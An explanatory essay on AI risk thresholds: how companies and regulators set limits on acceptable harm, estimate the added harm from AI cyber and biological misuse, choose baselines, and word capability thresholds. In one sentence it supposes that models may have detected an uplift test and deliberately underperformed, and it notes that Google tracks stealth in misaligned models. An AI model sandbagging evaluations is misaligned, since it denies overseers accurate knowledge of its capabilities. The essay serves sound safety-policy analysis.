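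Even when everyone is honest, expert disagreement can make it unclear whether a risk is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and one expert puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which is over the limit. The geometric average, which forecasters often use for numbers that differ by orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 32,000, which is under it. The choice of average would decide whether the company could release the model. A company should therefore choose how to combine estimates when it sets the limit, and it should publish the range of estimates as well as the average.

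A company may also lower its risk estimate to stay under the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve more assessors, including some from outside. They also suggest splitting a scenario into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. No single assessor could then easily skew the overall estimate. But splitting the work helps only if some of the assessors are independent of the company. If all five felt the same pressure and each halved their estimate, the overall estimate would be 32 times too low (2⁵ = 32).

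These objections rule out using a risk threshold as an automatic pass mark, but a published limit would still be useful. If a company states that it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths, critics can dispute both that figure and the risk estimate the company compares with it. A company without a stated limit still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, but outsiders can't tell how much.

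### What experts think

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in August 2025, is the first survey on the subject. The researchers invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 of them rated some or all of 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A public consultation with open questions had 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the survey.

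| Statement about risk thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| They should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| They should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below them | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable estimation methods makes them hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| There should be different ones for different types of harm | 1.22 |

The respondents were more enthusiastic about direct use than indirect use, the reverse of Koessler and colleagues' ranking. The wording may partly explain the difference, since respondents could agree that risk should "inform" a decision without committing to much. When asked about a strict rule that bars a company from deploying a system above the threshold, they gave an average rating of exactly zero. Most respondents therefore appear to think that risk estimates should influence decisions but not determine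 them.

Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of the sample, were less keen on tying capability thresholds to risk, rating the idea −0.08 on average, compared with 0.70 among everyone else. The group is small, but it includes the kind of people who would have to comply with the limits.

The survey is weaker evidence on whether anyone should use thresholds at all. Respondents were not asked that directly, and the survey paper acknowledges that the design may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both the survey and the paper by Koessler and colleagues, which supplied the survey's definition of a risk threshold. Small differences between ratings deserve little weight, because respondents favoured one threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25) and another for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), yet were neutral about a scheme with exactly those two tiers (0.02).

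### Who sets the limit, and whether benefits count

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set risk thresholds, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the company, but they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. The survey's respondents strongly opposed leaving thresholds to companies alone (−1.43). They also opposed leaving them to companies now and governments later (−1.03), and mildly opposed governments setting them alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

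A panel would bring in more of the relevant knowledge, but someone still has to make the final decision and answer for it. British practice suggests a way to do both, in which a public authority sets the limit after consulting the public. The regulator HSE reported in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its account of how it makes decisions, that consultation had identified no area where its proposed criteria would cause difficulties.

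HSE had earlier heard the argument that figures for nuclear risk were too uncertain and too hard for most people to understand, and replied that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how they are controlled. The same reply applies to AI, as long as whoever publishes the figures also states how uncertain they are.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should also weigh benefits when they set a limit, with larger benefits justifying a laxer one. Once the limit is set, a company should not be able to cite the benefits of a particular model as a reason to exceed it. Otherwise companies could exceed the limit whenever a model looked valuable, which is when the pressure to release it is strongest.

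Regulators have tried several ways to quantify the trade-off. Some look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. The survey's respondents were neutral about this approach (−0.02) and mildly favoured expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis (all about 0.6). Maritime regulators took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, measuring benefits by company revenue, and applied it to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries and would give the most profitable developers the laxest limits.

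In the middle region of the ALARP scheme, developers again have to weigh benefits against costs. HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned ten as a possible upper limit on the ratio of costs to benefits. Suppose Model A's risk fell in that region and a safeguard would cut its expected deaths from ten a year to five. The benefit would be worth £8.25 million a year, so at a ratio of ten the developer would have to pay up to £82.5 million a year for the safeguard. The calculation is simple, but it requires an estimate of expected deaths.

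### What companies have stated

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, graded twelve companies' frameworks and found that no company had stated a complete risk threshold. One of the things they graded was risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. The other nine scored below 10%, and the median was 7%.

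| What the graders looked for | Scores across the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A tolerance stated at least in words | 10% to 75% |
| A described scenario combined with a numerical probability | 10% for Meta, OpenAI and Magic; 0% for the rest |
| Severity and probability both in numbers | 0% for all |
| Public consultation or guidance from regulators on the tolerance | 10% for Google DeepMind; 0% for the rest |
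| Reasons for departing from the norms of other industries | 0% for all |

The highest scores went to companies that described severity. Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. xAI scored 50% in the same row for specifying harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company stated what probability of those outcomes it would accept. Google DeepMind declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models, saying its thresholds for them were still exploratory.

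These scores are based on published documents, so they could miss a limit that a company keeps internal. The grading also predates the second version of Meta's framework and the policy under which Anthropic publishes risk reports. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard. They suggest that companies may score badly on analysing risk because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for AI.

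That explanation plausibly accounts for the missing probabilities, but not for the last two rows of the table. A company can ask a regulator or the public how much risk is acceptable, or explain why its limit differs from the one used in aviation, without any new science.

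## Calculating the harm a model adds

To turn a limit on risk into a limit on capability, a developer has to estimate how much harm a model of a given capability would add to the harm that would happen anyway. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It proposes expected harm as a common unit because companies word their thresholds so differently that outsiders can hardly compare them.

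### From a limit on harm to a limit on capability

The calculation treats each route of attack separately. Stealing passwords by email is one route, and holding a large company's data to ransom is another. The expected harm from a route in a year is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. To get the harm a model adds, the developer subtracts the baseline from the harm with the model and sums the differences over all routes:

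added harm = Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

The subscript 1 marks values with the model, and 0 marks the baseline.

In an invented example with a single route, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The baseline harm is $200 million a year. If a regulator lets a model add $100 million a year, the total can rise to $300 million. With the number of attempts and the damage per success unchanged, that total corresponds to a success rate of 3%, which becomes the capability limit.

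The harm a model adds also depends on how the developer releases it. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 when anyone can send the model requests through a public interface (an API) and less than 1 when only vetted customers have access. It can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the weights, which anyone can then copy and modify. The table applies invented factors to a model that raises the success rate to 4%.

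| Release | Exposure factor | Harm the model adds in a year | Highest success rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | 0.3 | $60 million | 5.3% |
| Public API | 1 | $200 million | 3% |
| Open weights | 1.5 | $300 million | 2.7% |

The model stays within the limit only if the developer restricts access. A capability limit derived from a risk limit therefore applies to one way of releasing the model, and the developer has to recalculate it if they release the model differently.

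The exposure factor must multiply only the harm the model adds. One equation in the paper could be read as applying it to the total harm. In the example, restricting access would then cut the total from $400 million to $120 million, well below the $200 million that criminals caused before the model existed. The paper's tables avoid this error by scaling only the added harm.

A limit on the success rate also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the model drew in enough new criminals to raise attempts from 10,000 to 15,000, it would use up the whole $100 million without making anyone more likely to succeed. A test of the model's skill would not detect the increase in attempts.

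Evaluators can't observe the success rate of future criminals, so they split an attack into stages and multiply the probabilities of getting through each one, given success at the earlier stages. Suppose the 2% in the example comes from four stages with probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%. A model that raises the last probability to 30% brings the attack's overall chance of success to the 3% limit. A model that makes success at every stage about 11% more likely also reaches the limit, since 1.11⁴ ≈ 1.52. An evaluator who tested one stage at a time and looked for a large jump would miss the second model.

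### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced the estimate in early 2026 from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures on security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which the paper treats as a lower bound. Criminals were already using AI by early 2026, so the $500 billion may include some harm from AI, which a baseline without AI should exclude.

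The paper divides the $500 billion among ten routes by choosing values of N, P and h whose products add up to that total. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cause $4 million in harm each, for a total of $100 billion. The division is an assumption, since changing the amount for one route means changing another to keep the total the same.

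The paper then estimates the effect of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. The main evidence of its capability is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the model completed in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, and the earlier models in the comparison never did. The paper uses 60% as the success rate for new AI-assisted attacks on large companies and assumes that the model raises the number of attempts by 2% to 20%, depending on the route. For ransomware against large companies the increase is 10%, so the model adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

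The ten routes add up to $67.9 billion a year for a public API. The table shows how the total changes with the type of release and the baseline.

| Release | Added harm with a $500 billion baseline | Added harm with baselines from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
| API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
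| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion property damage threshold in California's SB 53. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose because the threshold applies to a single incident, while their total adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure to bring the total for a public release below $1 billion.

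The figure for vetted customers suggests that this is possible, but no measurements support it. The authors chose exposure factors from 0.001 for the least skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. They describe these as targets for an auditor to check against data such as how often identity checks let the wrong people through.

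The conclusion about public access is more robust, because the assumed increases in attempts would have to be about 68 times smaller to bring the total down to $1 billion. For password theft by email, that means an increase of 0.3% instead of 20%. The bigger doubt is about the main estimate's assumption that defenders gain nothing from AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where the authors believe defenders' own AI is most mature. If defensive AI cancelled half of that harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, or to $18.25 billion if it cancelled all of it. The authors don't consider a model that helps defenders more than attackers, which could make the net figure negative.

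The total may also be too low, because it counts only harm from the extra attempts. Criminals who would have attacked anyway can use the model too. On six routes, the paper assigns new attempts a higher success rate than attackers have without the model. If the existing attackers also reached those rates, the added harm would rise by another $96.5 billion. The paper's general formula includes this effect, but its dollar total does not.

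The paper also breaks the attack into stages, and multiplying the stage probabilities for an attack on a large company gives a success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulation. The paper takes those probabilities from a study of ransomware against smaller firms and does not resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion.

That change is small because the total hardly depends on the capability the simulation measures. The total is $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5's success rate and $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack. On these assumptions, the total for public access to any of the models is many times $1 billion, so the calculation can't show what level of skill the threshold should be set at.

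Anterola and colleagues base their proposed capability threshold on success in the simulated attack rather than on the harm calculation. A model would cross it by completing the attack often enough to rule out a true success rate of zero, with the computation per attempt and the number of attempts fixed in advance. They chose this threshold because models went from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it, and they say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The harm calculation is more informative about access, because it shows that the largest differences in estimated harm come from who can use the model. It also identifies which safeguards need to be measured.

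### Why biology gets no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues keep the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring an agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, releasing it and evading detection.

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage limits how much help with one stage can raise the overall chance. If planning succeeds half the time without a model and every time with one, the chance of completing the whole attack only doubles, and the stages that require materials and practical laboratory skill keep that chance low. But an attacker may have several ways through a stage, and a calculation that considers only one of them underestimates the danger. For example, two independent ways that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9² = 0.19).

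Researchers have tested some stages more than others. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. The closest evidence for the whole process comes from trials in which Anthropic compared people's work with and without its models. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the twofold increase Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. The models may also have detected the test and performed below their ability.

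Researchers can eventually check an estimate of ransomware attempts against records of attacks, but they have no comparable records for sophisticated biological attacks. These attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of the full process, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check their estimates. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to give a figure.

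To provide evidence for a threshold, experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, with a range for their uncertainty. A computer would then combine the estimates thousands of times. The threshold might apply if the chance of completing an attack at least doubled at the 90th percentile of those runs. The increase would have to come mainly from acquisition, preparation or release, because better planning advice changes little while the later stages remain hard.

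Declining to give a number is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the risk is low. Laboratory robots and AI protein-design tools are turning some practical obstacles into information problems, which models are good at solving. A developer that relies on those obstacles has to keep checking that they still exist.

### Bayesian networks

The dollar figures above come from multiplying single estimates together. This method doesn't show how uncertain the result is, and it can't easily represent a change in one factor that affects several others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity has a set of possible states with probabilities, and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the probabilities of the second depend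 on the state of the first.

A small invented network shows how it works. It starts with whether a phishing message is ordinary or tailored to its recipient by AI, with a 50% chance of each. The mail filter lets through 20% of ordinary messages and 40% of tailored ones. Recipients click on 12% of the ordinary messages that arrive and 54% of the tailored ones. These click rates come from an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite. An ordinary message therefore has a 2.4% chance of getting a click and a tailored one 21.6%, or 12% on average.

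If investigators then learn that 90% of messages are tailored, the average rises to 19.7%. They don't have to rebuild the network, because changing one figure updates every result that depends on it. They can also work backwards from a result to its likely cause. At the original 50%, a message that got a click has a 90% chance of being tailored (0.5 × 21.6 ÷ 12 = 0.9). Analysts can use such calculations to find which changes would be most likely to push risk over a limit, or which defence would lower it most.

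Engineers already use such networks for rare accidents, including ship collisions and fires that spread through chemical plants. The networks can combine test results, incident records and expert opinion, which suits a field where no single source is enough. They still simplify heavily, often treating a stage as either a success or a failure, although an intruder may only partly succeed and may leave traces that help defenders later. Someone also has to keep the networks up to date, including the arrows between nodes. Some of the available data comes from security companies, which have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats.

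Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a phishing network but don't use it to estimate a risk. Their diagram links factors such as an AI system's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. Opening a message is several steps from a financial loss, and the paper doesn't set a probability at which the loss would become intolerable. The paper makes a good case for the method, but a developer couldn't yet use it to set a threshold.

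### Asking experts for the missing numbers

SaferAI has gone further and filled in a set of networks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage of the attack. The stages are taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do.

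For the baseline, the researchers used incident data from before criminals used AI much. To estimate the effect of AI, they linked each factor to performance on a benchmark. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's companion paper, describes the procedure. An expert sees a task from the benchmark and imagines attackers with a model that can solve it. The expert then gives a best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value is in that range. After a group discussion, the experts estimate again. Asking for the range and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

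Linking factors to a benchmark lets experts make their estimates before an AI model exists, but it takes a lot of their time. The risk model for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms has ten factors and five benchmark tasks, so each expert may have to give 50 estimates per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists and recruited nine, who covered only that risk model.

For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts. A computer then drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them, many times over, to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of autumn 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline. A hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in the benchmarks raised them further.

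Expected losses fell in the other two models, which cover espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline and left out some of the very large losses that pull up an average. Part of the fall therefore comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

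The results of the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, depend heavily on who made the estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these quantities, so if all three were 70% too low, the estimated loss would be about 1/37 of the correct figure (0.3³ = 0.027). The human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times that of the simulated experts. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but the eight models that rely on simulated experts alone may well understate the risk.

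The human estimates have problems too. Some experts who disagreed with the group gave suitably wide ranges, but others were confident despite being far from the group. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling (2026)*, a workshop paper, attributes this difficulty to a shortage of people who understand both a dangerous field and AI development, and whose time is expensive. Participants suggested using professional forecasters as a partial substitute. They also suggested replacing or supplementing human experts with simulated ones, provided that the simulated experts follow the same structured procedure as people.

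Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond with new defences. The risk models also handle rare, very large losses poorly, which matters for a threshold meant to prevent catastrophes. In addition, AI models can now solve nearly all the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. The AI models that the researchers treated as current solved 55% of its tasks, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had excluded it because the best models solved about 93%. Once AI models can solve every task in a benchmark, it can't be used to measure differences between them.

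Even so, the method improves on an unexplained judgement, because a critic can look up the assumed number of attackers, replace it and see how the result changes. For now, the results are more useful for deciding which assumption to investigate next than for deciding whether a model's expected harm is within a limit.

### The choice of baseline

All these calculations subtract a baseline, and companies disagree about what it should be. A fixed baseline is the situation in a chosen year, or a world without generative AI. A moving baseline includes the tools and models available when the developer assesses a new model, so the result is the new model's marginal risk. The table follows the Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' rules in June 2025. The comparisons for OpenAI and Google come from the threshold texts that Anterola and colleagues collected.

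| Company | What it compares the model with | What it may do if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The situation in 2023, before counting safeguards | Reconsider its required safeguards, while staying more cautious than the rival and calling for regulation |
| OpenAI | For biology, the tools available in 2021 | Adjust its safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, while saying so publicly and staying more protective than the rival |
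| Google | For cyberattacks, a world without generative AI (September 2025 version) | Lower its security level if the model is much like widely available ones that have caused no severe harm |
| Microsoft | Current tools, including open-weight models | The comparison already includes rivals' models |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other frontier models | The comparison already included rivals' models |
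| Amazon | Existing tools and published research | The comparison already includes existing tools |

Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks, and Meta has changed its rule on rivals' models.

Anthropic measured danger against a fixed year but let rivals' behaviour influence the safeguards it required. Under Microsoft's rule, a rival's release changes the baseline against which risk is measured. Outsiders can see when a company with a fixed baseline relaxes its safeguards, provided it announces the decision. With a moving baseline, the estimated risk falls without the company making a decision it could announce.

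The danger of a moving baseline is risk creep, in which many small increases add up to a large one. In the earlier invented example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, each success causes $1 million in harm, and the limit on added harm is $100 million. Suppose each new model on the market raises their success rate by half a percentage point.

| Model | Success rate | Harm added since the previous model | Harm added since the original baseline |
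|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | – |
| First | 2.5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Second | 3.0% | $50 million | $100 million |
| Third | 3.5% | $50 million | $150 million |
| Fourth | 4.0% | $50 million | $200 million |
| Fifth | 4.5% | $50 million | $250 million |
| Sixth | 5.0% | $50 million | $300 million |

With a moving baseline, every model stays well under the limit, even though total harm rises from $200 million to $500 million a year. The third model would exceed the limit if the baseline were fixed. This can happen even when every company acts in good faith. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each model with earlier ones can make rising danger look like acceptable progress. A single careless release can also raise the baseline at once for every company that follows.

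The usual objection to a fixed baseline is that it penalises careful companies. Suppose a rival has already published the weights of a model that raises the success rate to 4%. If a second company released an equally capable model to the public, that model would count as adding $200 million in harm against the original baseline. Yet withholding it would prevent little harm, and the company would lose customers. The Forum doubts that companies could keep to a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards, and notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

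The reply is a persuasive argument against withholding a model but a weaker one against adding safeguards. In the earlier table, restricting the same 4% model to vetted customers reduced its added harm to $60 million, which is within the limit even on the fixed baseline. The careful company could therefore still sell the model to those customers. It would have to pay for safeguards and would lose some customers, which may be expensive but less so than losing the whole product. A rival's model is also a poor excuse if the rival can still withdraw it or add protections, but published weights are different because nobody can recall the copies.

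A company could calculate and publish both the harm added since a fixed year and the marginal harm. The first figure shows how much the danger has grown, which a regulator needs to know before deciding whether the whole industry requires stronger safeguards. The second shows how much harm one company would prevent by withholding one model. If companies published both, a company that used the marginal figure to justify relaxing its safeguards would also have to show how much total risk it was accepting.

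Fixed baselines become harder to estimate over time. Murray and colleagues already had to use statistics that were two or three years old to describe cybercrime without AI, even though ransom payments can change greatly from year to year. By 2030, nobody will be able to observe how criminals would have fared with only the tools of 2021 or 2023. Companies that want to use those years as a baseline should therefore record the evidence now, including the results of people who attempt the test tasks without AI.

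## Writing a capability threshold

Once a company has chosen a baseline and decided how much added harm it will accept, it has to write down what a model must be able to do before the company acts. This capability threshold is usually one or two sentences long, and which models cross it depends on small choices of wording.

### The parts of the sentence

Anthropic's wording of May 2025 is a good example because it left out little. Under it, the company would strengthen its safeguards for a model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who wanted to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief collected this text and those of five other companies, and the six texts differ in each of the first four parts below.

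| Part | Anthropic, May 2025 | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | Amazon: producing and deploying one |
| Person helped | Basic STEM background, with funding and up to a year | Microsoft, in some of its levels: an expert with a PhD |
| Comparison | What was online in 2023 | OpenAI: the tools of 2021 |
| Size of the uplift | "Significantly" | Amazon: "material"; OpenAI: "meaningful" |
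| State of the model | Full access | xAI: the model's answers with safeguards on |

Because Anthropic's task uses "or", a model that helped people obtain a dangerous agent would cross the threshold even if it couldn't help with any later step. Amazon's uses "and", so the model has to get someone all the way to a usable weapon. Anthropic's wording has since moved closer to Amazon's. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, covers models that significantly help people "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Read literally, that is a higher bar than the old one. The new wording also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

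A less skilled person needs more help from the model, so a threshold about novices is harder to reach than one about experts. But there are far more novices, so crossing it puts the weapon within reach of many more people. Time and money also matter, because a novice with a year and a budget can recover from failures that would stop one with only a weekend. Anthropic's 2025 text specified how much time and money the person had, but its current text for the same threat does not.

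None of the six companies gives a number for the size of the uplift. The Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves what counts as significant, and that this makes thresholds hard to compare between companies. It suggests that the industry agree on a definition.

Finally, the company has to say whether evaluators test the model with its safeguards on. For a capability threshold, the safeguards should be off. A model trained to refuse can seem to lack an ability that someone would get by stealing the weights or finding a way around the refusals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Google DeepMind's evaluators also try to give the model the extra tools and computing time that a determined user would.

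### Four ways to describe an ability

Some thresholds describe what a model can do on its own. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one way a model can reach the Critical level in biology is by being able to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory tools. Evaluators can test for this without recruiting volunteers and repeat the test on every new model. But a model can help a person cause harm well before it can do so alone, so a company that relied only on this kind of threshold would often act too late.

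Uplift thresholds, such as Anthropic's from 2025, describe what a person can do with the model's help, which is closer to how misuse would happen. Testing them properly is expensive because evaluators have to recruit two groups of people, one with the model and one without, and watch them work for weeks. The company may release a better model before the results are in.

Anthropic worded its second biological threshold differently, in terms of whether a model can substitute for a scarce expert. The threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, there are perhaps a few hundred such specialists, the team might have millions of dollars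 and recent PhDs from top programmes, and "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also has a threshold for automated AI research based on replacing people, in that case its own researchers.

The corresponding threshold in 2025 was an uplift threshold, which covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The new wording is more clearly connected to harm because it specifies the obstacle, a shortage of specialists. If that shortage is what stops most groups, a model that ends it increases the number of groups that could try. Evaluators also know which skill to look for. The threshold is still very hard to test, because the people best able to judge whether a model can replace a leading weapons scientist are the few hundred such scientists, and nobody can let a test team finish a weapons project.

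A company can also use a benchmark score as the threshold. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised in its 2024 policy to begin full dangerous-capability testing once its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. xAI's August 2025 framework limited models to answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about weapons of mass destruction. Jackson and colleagues found that, for cyberattacks, xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" and had not yet set a threshold.

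Magic's number measures general programming ability, which is only loosely connected with any weapon. xAI's measures how well the safeguards work, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass as long as it kept refusing harmful requests. That is a reasonable condition for release, but it doesn't show when a dangerous ability has appeared, which a company needs to know when deciding how well to guard the weights.

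A major advantage of benchmark thresholds is that outsiders can check them. Magic sensibly used a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench as a signal to start looking for danger, not as evidence of danger. But leading models had passed that score by 2025, so the signal is now of little use.

### Biology, where the companies mostly agree

The table shows who the companies have in mind. The Amazon and Microsoft entries are as the Forum recorded them in May 2025. Google's comes from version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025.

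| Company | Known weapon, person with limited training | New weapon, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team without a leading specialist |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Critical: an expert developing a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | A person with few resources, who becomes much more able to cause mass casualties | None |
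| Amazon | A person who is not a subject expert and can then "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon | None |
| Microsoft | High: a person with a STEM education. Critical: a low-skilled person | High: an expert with a PhD. Critical: the same, for a highly dangerous new threat |

The same label can mean different things at different companies. A model that made it much easier for a low-skilled person to build a known weapon would be Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI, which reserves Critical for new threats and for models that work without human help. Under its framework, OpenAI may deploy a High model once it has adequate safeguards, but if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards and security would be good enough.

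The left-hand column still shows a good deal of agreement, which the Forum turned into a common threshold. A model meets it if it can significantly enable people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources. The experts from universities, industry and government who took part in the Forum's discussions agreed fully only about low-skilled people. Several companies also have thresholds for help given to experts and state programmes, but the Forum found no consensus on those.

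The Forum lists five kinds of task that would indicate that a model is near the line if it does them much better than the baseline resources:

- generating or judging ideas for a biological threat through expert-level scientific reasoning;
- helping to acquire materials and equipment;
- helping to design and formulate a weapon, for instance by finding out why a protocol has failed;
- helping to release it;
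- carrying out biological research and development independently.

No single test result would settle the matter, and the Forum says it is unclear what combination of evidence would.

This modest threshold describes what six members had already written, so some agreement was guaranteed, and like their versions it leaves "significantly" undefined. The Forum also recommends using it mainly to decide whether a model needs more assessment or more safeguards. The loose wording matters little there, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. It would matter much more in a rule that barred a release. The threshold is probably most useful to companies that have no framework yet, and to regulators, who can start from a sentence that six large developers have in effect accepted.

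### Google's tracked levels

A model might fall just short of enabling mass casualties and still help somebody do serious harm. A company whose only threshold is for catastrophes has no prescribed response to that model.

Google DeepMind filled part of the gap on 17 April 2026 with version 3.1 of its framework, the newest listed that summer on its page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework's main thresholds are called critical capability levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities it would need. Version 3.1 adds lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which Google updated the day it released version 3.1, presents them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

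A model that reaches a tracked or critical level must be assessed for the risk that remains after safeguards. For critical levels only, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

Google has tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misaligned models, where it tracks stealth and a model's awareness of its own situation. It has none for cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The omission of cyber is odd because cyberattacks range from a stolen password to a national blackout, so there are more kinds of harm below "severe" than in biology. Google says it may add levels as its threat modelling develops.

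An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the tracked levels as an improvement but noted that the framework still depends on Google's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. A lower threshold doesn't fix either problem, but it requires Google to exercise that judgement earlier, when less depends on the answer.

### Cyber, where one model can get two answers

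In cybersecurity the companies diverge much more.

| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction |
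| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
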